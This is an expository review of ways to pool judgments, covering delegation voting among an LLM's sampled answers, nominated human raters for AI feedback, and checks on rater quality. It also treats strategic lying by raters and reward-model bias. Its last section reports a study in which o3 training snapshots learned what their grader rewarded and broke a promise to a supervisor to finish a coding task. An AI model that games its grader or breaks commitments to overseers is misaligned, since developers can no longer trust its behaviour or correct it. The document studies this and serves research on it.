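Medical studies provide better evidence that pooling human judgments can work. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining radiologists' independent readings of mammograms could outperform the best radiologist. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled diagnoses kept improving as groups grew to nine, and that groups of nonspecialists beat individual specialists.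 Pooling nine models helped much less in Kohli's tests, though the tasks were different.

### Delegation between groups of answers

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested whether delegation could correct some of the cases where the majority of a language model's repeated answers is wrong. They describe their method as the first to pool such answers with a delegation graph. EigenBench had ranked models by passing trust between them, and Ai, Pan and colleagues had reweighted panels of models, but neither passed votes from one voter to another.

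The voters in this experiment were groups of answers from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question 128 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. The program divides these into 16 groups of eight, and each group's choice is its most common answer.
2. Each group keeps a share α of its vote, which depends on how consistent its eight answers are. If all eight agree, it keeps the whole vote. If they split five to three, it keeps 65%, and if they are widely scattered, it keeps almost nothing.
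3. The group passes the rest to other groups with similar reasoning. A second model converts each written explanation into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The program subtracts the average list for the question, because explanations of the same question all look alike at first. It then divides the delegated share in proportion to similarity and gives nothing to groups whose reasoning points the opposite way.

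The program counts the votes by treating them as moving through an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and an absorbing state is one that it never leaves. Here the groups are ordinary states and the answers are absorbing ones. A vote that reaches a group has probability α of moving to that group's answer and stopping there. Otherwise it moves to another group, and the process repeats with that group's α. For each answer, the program adds up the probabilities that each of the 16 votes stops there, then picks the answer with the highest total.

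The method comes from an earlier paper, *Propagational Proxy Voting* (2025). Ordinary liquid democracy is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1, so a vote either stops or is passed on in full.

### When a minority can win

Sakai and colleagues worked out exactly when delegation overturns a majority in a simplified case. Suppose k groups choose one answer and m choose another, with k > m and n = k + m, and groups on the same side behave alike. For every vote a majority group casts, it passes on d₁ = (1 − α₁) / α₁ votes, and a share λ₁ of those goes to minority groups. Let d₂ and λ₂ be the same quantities for the minority.

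If the result is a tie, each answer ends up with n/2 votes. The majority side started with k votes, lost (n/2)d₁λ₁ to the other side and gained (n/2)d₂λ₂ from it. A tie therefore requires

k − (n/2)(d₁λ₁ − d₂λ₂) = n/2.

Rearranging this shows that the minority wins when

n(d₁λ₁ − d₂λ₂) > k − m.

The right-hand side is the majority's lead. The left-hand side is large when majority groups are unsure of their answer and pass their votes to the minority, while minority groups keep their votes or pass them to other minority groups.

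In one philosophy question from the experiment, ten groups chose the wrong answer and six chose the right one:

| | Wrong majority | Right minority |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 6 |
| Average share of vote kept (α) | 0.287 | 0.327 |
| Votes passed on per vote cast (d) | 2.49 | 2.06 |
| Share of those that crosses over (λ) | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Average similarity of reasoning within the side | 0.05 | 0.52 |
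| Final votes | 7.06 | 8.94 |

The left-hand side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4. This is more than the majority's lead of 4, so the minority wins.

The right answer won because the six groups behind it had reached it by much the same argument, while the ten groups in the majority had reached the wrong answer by unrelated routes. If every group had divided its delegated votes evenly among the others, 40% of the majority's would have gone to the minority and 67% of the minority's to the majority. Instead, more than half of the majority's went to the minority, and less than half of the minority's went to the majority. Consistency doesn't explain the result, because both sides were about equally unsure. If each group had cast only the share it kept, the wrong answer would have won by 2.87 to 1.96. The outcome was fragile, because the majority would have won if the minority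 had sent it about 52% of its delegated votes instead of 48%.

The simplified condition predicted the outcome of the full calculation on 96.5% of the contested questions where one of the two leading answers won. It also implies that a majority of 12 to 4 can't lose if its groups keep at least two-thirds of their votes on average. Some condition like this is unavoidable because Kahng and colleagues proved that no useful local rule is always harmless.

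### A small gain over majority vote

On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and majority vote 40.7%. On the 8,099 questions where no answer had support from at least 12 groups, the figures were 30.2% and 28.0%. Delegation corrected a wrong majority answer on 366 questions and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 185. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

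The comparison favored delegation in two ways. Sakai and colleagues counted every tied majority vote as wrong, although a random choice would have got some of them right. On one economics question, the groups split eight to eight and delegation picked the right side, which counted as a win over majority vote. The researchers also took the majority over the 16 groups, so a group split five to three counted as much as a unanimous one. A simple count of all 128 answers would have used some of the information about consistency that delegation used. However, the gain disappeared when the researchers compared explanations without subtracting the average for the question, which made all the groups look almost equally similar. This suggests that the pattern of delegation contributed something beyond breaking ties.

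Shared errors limited what any method could achieve. On 55% of the questions, none of the 16 groups chose the right answer.

Delegation also fails when the model is consistently wrong. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. The wrong groups were more consistent, so they kept more of their votes and won. Reversing the rule, so that inconsistent groups kept more votes, would have given the right answer here, but the original rule was better over the whole test. On 100 questions, Sakai and colleagues tried two ways of choosing between rules without an answer key, and neither beat the best single rule. The condition for overturning a majority has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on which side is right.

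Scoring the quality of other groups didn't help groups choose where to send their votes. The researchers tested five ways of deciding how much voting weight a group keeps, each with one of four quality scores or none. None of the 25 combinations beat similarity alone, and 11 did significantly worse. The researchers suggest that the chain already filters out poor delegates, since an unsure group passes on most of the weight it receives. The model's ratings of its own answers didn't help either. The quarter of groups whose answers it rated most likely to be true were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups.

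Examining the arguments may work better than measuring how similar they are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arranged several small models' solutions in a tree and had another model judge the steps where the solutions diverged. This method was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority vote. When the majority was wrong but some solution was right, it chose the right answer on 65% of those problems in one mathematics test and 82% in another. But the researchers trained the judging model on problems with known answers, which delegation didn't need.

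### What carries over to people

The formulas apply to any raters. People who share a misleading source lose effective votes just as models do, and the condition for overturning a majority is the same whether people or models delegate.

The measurements are harder to apply to people. A program can ask a model the same question eight times and see whether its answers vary, but a person would remember the first answer. People could state their confidence instead, though the model's ratings of its own answers suggest this may be a poor substitute. Comparing people's reasoning would require each of them to write an explanation, which would take much of the effort that delegation is meant to save.

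The experiment also does not test whether people can recognise expertise. All 16 groups came from the same model and differed only by chance, so none had special expertise for the others to recognise. The groups also could not campaign, copy a popular choice or sell their votes.

Similar reasoning may also mean something different among people than among samples from one model, which at least reach their answers separately. If six raters give the same argument because they read the same article, their agreement should count for little more than one vote, but a rule that rewards similarity would give them the votes of everyone whose reasoning was less uniform. A developer would need to know where the arguments came from before delegating votes based on similarity.

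An example in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* shows that shared sources also complicate the choice of delegate. Suppose half the members of a large group are each right 60% of the time, whether or not a public report is accurate. The other half rely on the report. They are always right when it is accurate and right 30% of the time when it is misleading, and the two cases are equally likely. Their average accuracy is higher, at 65%, but when the report is misleading, only 45% of all votes are correct and the majority is almost certainly wrong. If each of them delegates to a different member of the first half, the group is almost always right, even though the delegates are less accurate on average. Raters who chose delegates by overall score would instead delegate to the half that relies on the report.

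## Nominated raters in an AI feedback pipeline

A developer could let human raters delegate item by item. Before work begins, each rater nominates a colleague for each topic, such as medicine, law or programming. When a rater receives a pair of AI outputs to compare, they either label it or pass it to their nominee for that topic, who can do the same. Whoever labels the item does so once, and the label also counts for everyone who passed it along. If an item comes back to someone who has already passed it on, that person has to label it. The developer trains the reward model on the weighted labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) separates the choices a developer makes about eliciting feedback, pooling it and optimising the model. Nominations change how feedback is elicited and pooled, but not how the model is optimised.

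Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a pipeline with human raters. The nearest attempts used software as voters. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, the voters were groups of answers from a single language model. *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (2024) applied delegation to machine-learning classifiers. It cites one earlier attempt to do so, in which a single round of delegation barely improved accuracy. Research on crowdsourcing uses the term "task delegation", but *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses it for algorithms that match tasks to workers, so the workers don't choose one another.

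### Fifteen ordinary raters or three nominees

Without a trial, arithmetic can at least show how good the nominees would have to be. Suppose a developer has fifteen raters who are each right 65% of the time, and that they all pass their items to three nominees. If errors are independent, majority votes give these results:

| Who labels each item | Labels per item | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
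| Fifteen raters, each right 65% of the time | 15 | 88.7% |
| Three raters, each right 65% of the time | 3 | 71.8% |
| Three nominees, each right 72% of the time | 3 | 80.9% |
| Three nominees, each right 80% of the time | 3 | 89.6% |
| Five nominees, each right 80% of the time | 5 | 94.2% |

Three nominees match the fifteen raters if each is right about 79% of the time. At 80%, they are less than one percentage point more accurate than the full group, but they need only a fifth of the labels. Much of the possible gain is therefore saved labour, which the developer could use to label five times as many items or to add two more nominees. The saving disappears if nominees charge five times as much per label.

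For a developer who collects only three labels per item anyway, however, nominees who are right 72% of the time are a clear improvement, because they replace three ordinary raters instead of fifteen. In this case, any nominee who is more accurate than the average rater improves the labels.

With three nominees, the weights matter only if one person holds a majority. If one nominee holds eight of the fifteen votes, that person decides alone and accuracy falls from 89.6% to 80%. This could easily happen, since people in experiments delegated far more than was good for their group. Raters might also nominate an AI model, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable agent could accumulate delegations from many users. The nominees' errors may not be independent, in which case three nominees are worth fewer than three independent votes.

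### How well nominations track accuracy

The outcome then depends on whether raters nominate the best judges. In quizzes that Berinsky and colleagues ran among acquaintances, the average delegate was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the average participant. A majority vote of three nominees who are each right 69% of the time is right 77% of the time, well below what fifteen raters achieve.

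Professional reputation may be an even weaker guide. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. The participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field, then answered five to ten of them. They agreed closely about who was expert, with a correlation of 0.85 between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings, even though some groups had heard only a one-minute introduction from each member.

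These ratings were poor predictors of who would answer well. Highly rated people were slightly more accurate in most of the workshops, but the correlation averaged about 0.2 and was never statistically significant. With so few questions, luck had a large effect on each person's score, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher. Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average estimate usually matched or beat that of its most highly regarded member. That comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's estimates from after a discussion that improved accuracy, but the individual's from before it.

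In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people made estimates about natural resources. Of these, 18 had joined because another participant recommended them, and they were not clearly more accurate than the rest.

Two field experiments are more encouraging. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank themselves and their neighbours by how much a $100 grant would raise their profits. They then gave grants to a random third of the owners. The average return was 9.4% a month, but 24% to 30% for owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third. Neighbours knew things about the owners that age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't reveal.

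The other experiment took place on oDesk, a freelancing website. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) hired people whom existing workers had referred and compared them with other applicants. Referred workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to submit their work and to do so on time, according to *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL. They also did better in a job for which nobody had referred them. Referrals from high performers were especially informative, which supports giving more weight to endorsements from good raters, as trust scores do. But these jobs mostly tested diligence, with tasks such as checking a website every day, and a diligent rater can still judge badly.

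One likely reason the results differ is that neighbours can see whose shop is doing well and colleagues can see who meets deadlines, whereas specialists seldom find out whose estimates were right. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the difference, since Burgman and colleagues got similar results whether or not the specialists knew one another. Raters of AI outputs are in much the same position as the specialists, though they may know of someone's record elsewhere, such as that of a pharmacist whose mistakes would have come to light at work.

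The size of the gain also depends on how much raters differ. Suppose the number of nominations a rater receives has a correlation of r with their accuracy, and accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. The three most-nominated raters out of fifteen are then more accurate than average by about 1.31 × r × s. If s is 10 percentage points, about two-thirds of the raters are right between 55% and 75% of the time, and the results are:

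| Correlation between nominations and accuracy | Average accuracy of the nominees | Majority of three nominees is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 80% |
| 1 | 78% | 88% |

Even perfect nominations don't quite match a majority of all fifteen raters here. If s is 15 points, three nominees match that majority at a correlation of about 0.7. Nominations are therefore most useful for specialised topics, where a few raters are far better than the others.

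Nominations may also become less honest once they carry rewards. In the Indian experiment, some owners knew their rankings would affect who received a grant. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* reports that this reduced the accuracy of the rankings by 30% to 34%, because people favoured friends and family. Small payments for accurate rankings more than doubled accuracy, even when grants were at stake. If raters gain pay or influence from nominations, a developer could similarly reward them when their nominees do well on items with known answers.

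### Questions with known answers

If the developer has such items, it can also use them to test every rater directly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) require test questions hidden among ordinary items to have almost certain answers and to look like all the others. They find such questions by having an existing reward model pick the comparisons it is most certain about, which people can then check. Among the tenth of items the model was most certain about, its choices matched more than 90% of the human labels on most of the six datasets.

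They tested the method with 90 people recruited online. Some hidden questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on the remaining items. This difference was larger when the hidden questions were ordinary comparisons, so those were better at identifying good raters.

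The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because raters can learn to exploit a smaller set. But it takes about 300 questions to distinguish a nominee who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 72% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. Testing all fifteen raters would take 4,500 answers, compared with 900 for three nominees. Nominations could therefore serve as a shortlist of people to test.

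Raters who earn a bonus for passing a test may also work just hard enough to pass, and a more precise test makes this easier. The developer's loss from not being able to observe effort then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n), where n is the number of test questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues proved that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the bonus rises steadily with the score, so the same increase in questions would reduce it by a factor of 4.

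Hidden test questions must have clear answers, so they can't cover difficult items whose answers nobody can verify. They show which raters pay attention to easy items, which a rater can do without being able to judge hard ones. If a reward model chooses the questions and is confidently wrong about one, a rater who notices the mistake fails the test.

### Expert checks and repeated items

Many developers have an expert check a sample of each rater's labels, but two careful people often disagree on matters of preference. Suppose that on every comparison, 75% of people would choose the same answer. A careful rater then agrees with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items agrees 60% of the time. The expert has to check many items to detect such a small difference.

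Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks would be needed on four real datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, an expert might have to judge several hundred of them again. As the researchers point out, a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

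They recommend giving raters some items twice and measuring how often each rater repeats the same choice. If careful raters do so 90% of the time, someone who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items does so 82% of the time, a much larger difference than expert checks would show. But careful raters may not be that consistent. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If that is typical of careful raters, the careless rater would repeat 64.4%, and repeating items would have almost no advantage over expert checks.

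Repeating items works even when nobody knows the right answer, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a rater who always chooses the longer answer gets a perfect score. An expert's check depends on the expert's ability. On items the expert can't judge, it measures whether the rater and the expert make the same mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy from the labels alone

Statistical methods need neither an expert nor special questions. One example is the method described earlier, which alternately refines its estimates of the answers and of the raters. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the best-known version in 1979.

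The approach can work even when people judge answers to their own questions. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, but a developer can't hide test questions among users' own queries or make users repeat them. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better. Attentive users should prefer the better model's answers more often, while careless users should choose each model about equally often. The developer can then estimate each user's attentiveness and train only on labels from attentive users.

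Labels alone can't always show how attentive a user is. A user who picks the better model's answers 60% of the time could be attentive but comparing two models of similar quality, where the better one may deserve to win only 60% of the time. Or the better model should always win, but the user pays attention to only a fifth of the items and guesses on the rest, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% is also 60%. Cai and Li therefore need outside information about how often the better model should win, which they suggest getting from engineers or language experts who label a few dozen examples. Even with this information, a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

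Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, four raters are right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while an independent expert is right 70% of the time. The expert agrees with the four on 54% of the items. A program that assumes independent errors will estimate that the four are almost always right and that the expert is barely better than chance. Unless some answers can be verified, no one can detect this error from the labels.

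### Predicting what a trusted judge would say

Another option is to define the correct label as the one a trusted person would give after careful thought. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed this for online discussions. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a model learns to predict the moderator's verdict on the others, mainly from users' votes. For AI feedback, the raters' labels would take the place of the votes. Unlike nomination, this method doesn't require raters to know who among them is accurate.

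*Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (Wei Dai, 2016) suggests combining a machine-learning model with Vitalik Buterin's proposal to have people bet on what the moderator would decide. The model would set the initial odds, people could bet against it when they spotted a mistake, and the moderator would review the most disputed comments. In the discussion that followed, Christiano wrote that he saw no theoretical minimum on how many comments the moderator would have to review. But some reviews are needed to show bettors how the moderator thinks and to move money from bad predictors to good ones.

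*Venire* (2024) later applied part of this idea in software. It used machine learning to identify moderation cases likely to divide an online community's moderators, and recommended sending them to a panel. In simulations on a large dataset of toxic comments, it was effective at choosing which cases needed a panel.

Reviewing only disputed items misses mistakes that all the raters share, because nobody disputes them. A developer should therefore also check items at random. If all the raters are wrong about the same 5% of items, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those items.

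The trusted judge's accuracy limits this method. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a model that predicts the judge perfectly is also right 80% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen independent raters, each right 65% of the time, would do better. On items that the judge can't verify, the model will learn the judge's mistakes, and further checks by the same judge will confirm them.

### Dishonest labels

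All these methods can identify careless raters, but a careful rater may give false labels to influence the finished AI. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a model where people differ in how much they care about features of an answer, such as length or tone. The developer estimates each person's preferences and trains the AI to satisfy them as well as possible on average.

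They proved that a single dishonest rater can make one existing method of this kind produce an almost arbitrarily bad result. In their example, one rater disagrees with all the others about what matters. This rater steers the AI towards their own preferred answers by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one. This is a worst case, and the method they analysed estimates each person's preferences separately, which ordinary reward models don't do. But they cite earlier work showing that ordinary training also gives raters reasons to misreport their preferences, because it works much like the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for rank. Under that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

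A method is strategyproof if no one can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, or about 7% with fifteen raters. This is because such a method must either follow one particular rater's preferences or choose between two options fixed in advance, and either approach can be terrible for nearly everyone.

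The remedy uses medians, which give up perfect protection against lying. Suppose five raters value formality at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.24 and the median is 0.2. If the last rater reports 10 instead, the average jumps to 2.16 but the median stays at 0.2. The method takes the median for each feature, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates that fit the data. Under further assumptions about which combinations of features the AI can produce, a rater gains little by lying, and the chosen policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and labels both grow.

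Nominations weaken this protection because fewer independent people provide the labels. With plentiful labels, the remaining error bound for k raters is proportional to 1/√k, so replacing fifteen raters with three makes it about 2.2 times as large. If the developer instead counts each nominee's preferences once for every vote they hold, someone with eight of the fifteen votes determines every median. Nominees with more weight also have more to gain from lying and more to offer anyone who wants to bribe them.

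### A model that learns its raters' tastes

Even honest nominees can distort a model, because training rewards whatever they like. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, one of fifteen raters always picks the more formal one and the other fourteen choose at random. The formal answer gets 53% of the votes on average, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all the votes gives formality a bonus of about 0.13 points. If nominations give the rater who prefers formality five of the fifteen votes, the formal answer gets 67% and the bonus rises to 0.69 points. The language model can then raise its score on every question by sounding formal.

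The model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in snapshots of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 taken during reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the automated grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

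| | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Later snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshot's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. In these tests, the grader supposedly preferred a different programming style from the users or developers. The snapshots had received no safety training, so the results may not apply to released models.

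Applying these results to rater weights is an inference, because the grader was automated and the researchers didn't vary how much each person's judgments counted. But a reward model trained mainly on a few nominees' labels reflects their tastes, so a language model that has learned to tailor its answers to its grader would be rewarded for tailoring them to those nominees. Their shared habits and blind spots might be easier to learn when there are fewer of them.

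The nominees would be poorly placed to notice that a model had learned their tastes. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's goals as long as both aims favor the same behavior. A developer could have people whose labels weren't used in training compare the model's outputs from before and after training. If the nominees see a large improvement and these outsiders don't, the model has probably learned the nominees' tastes.
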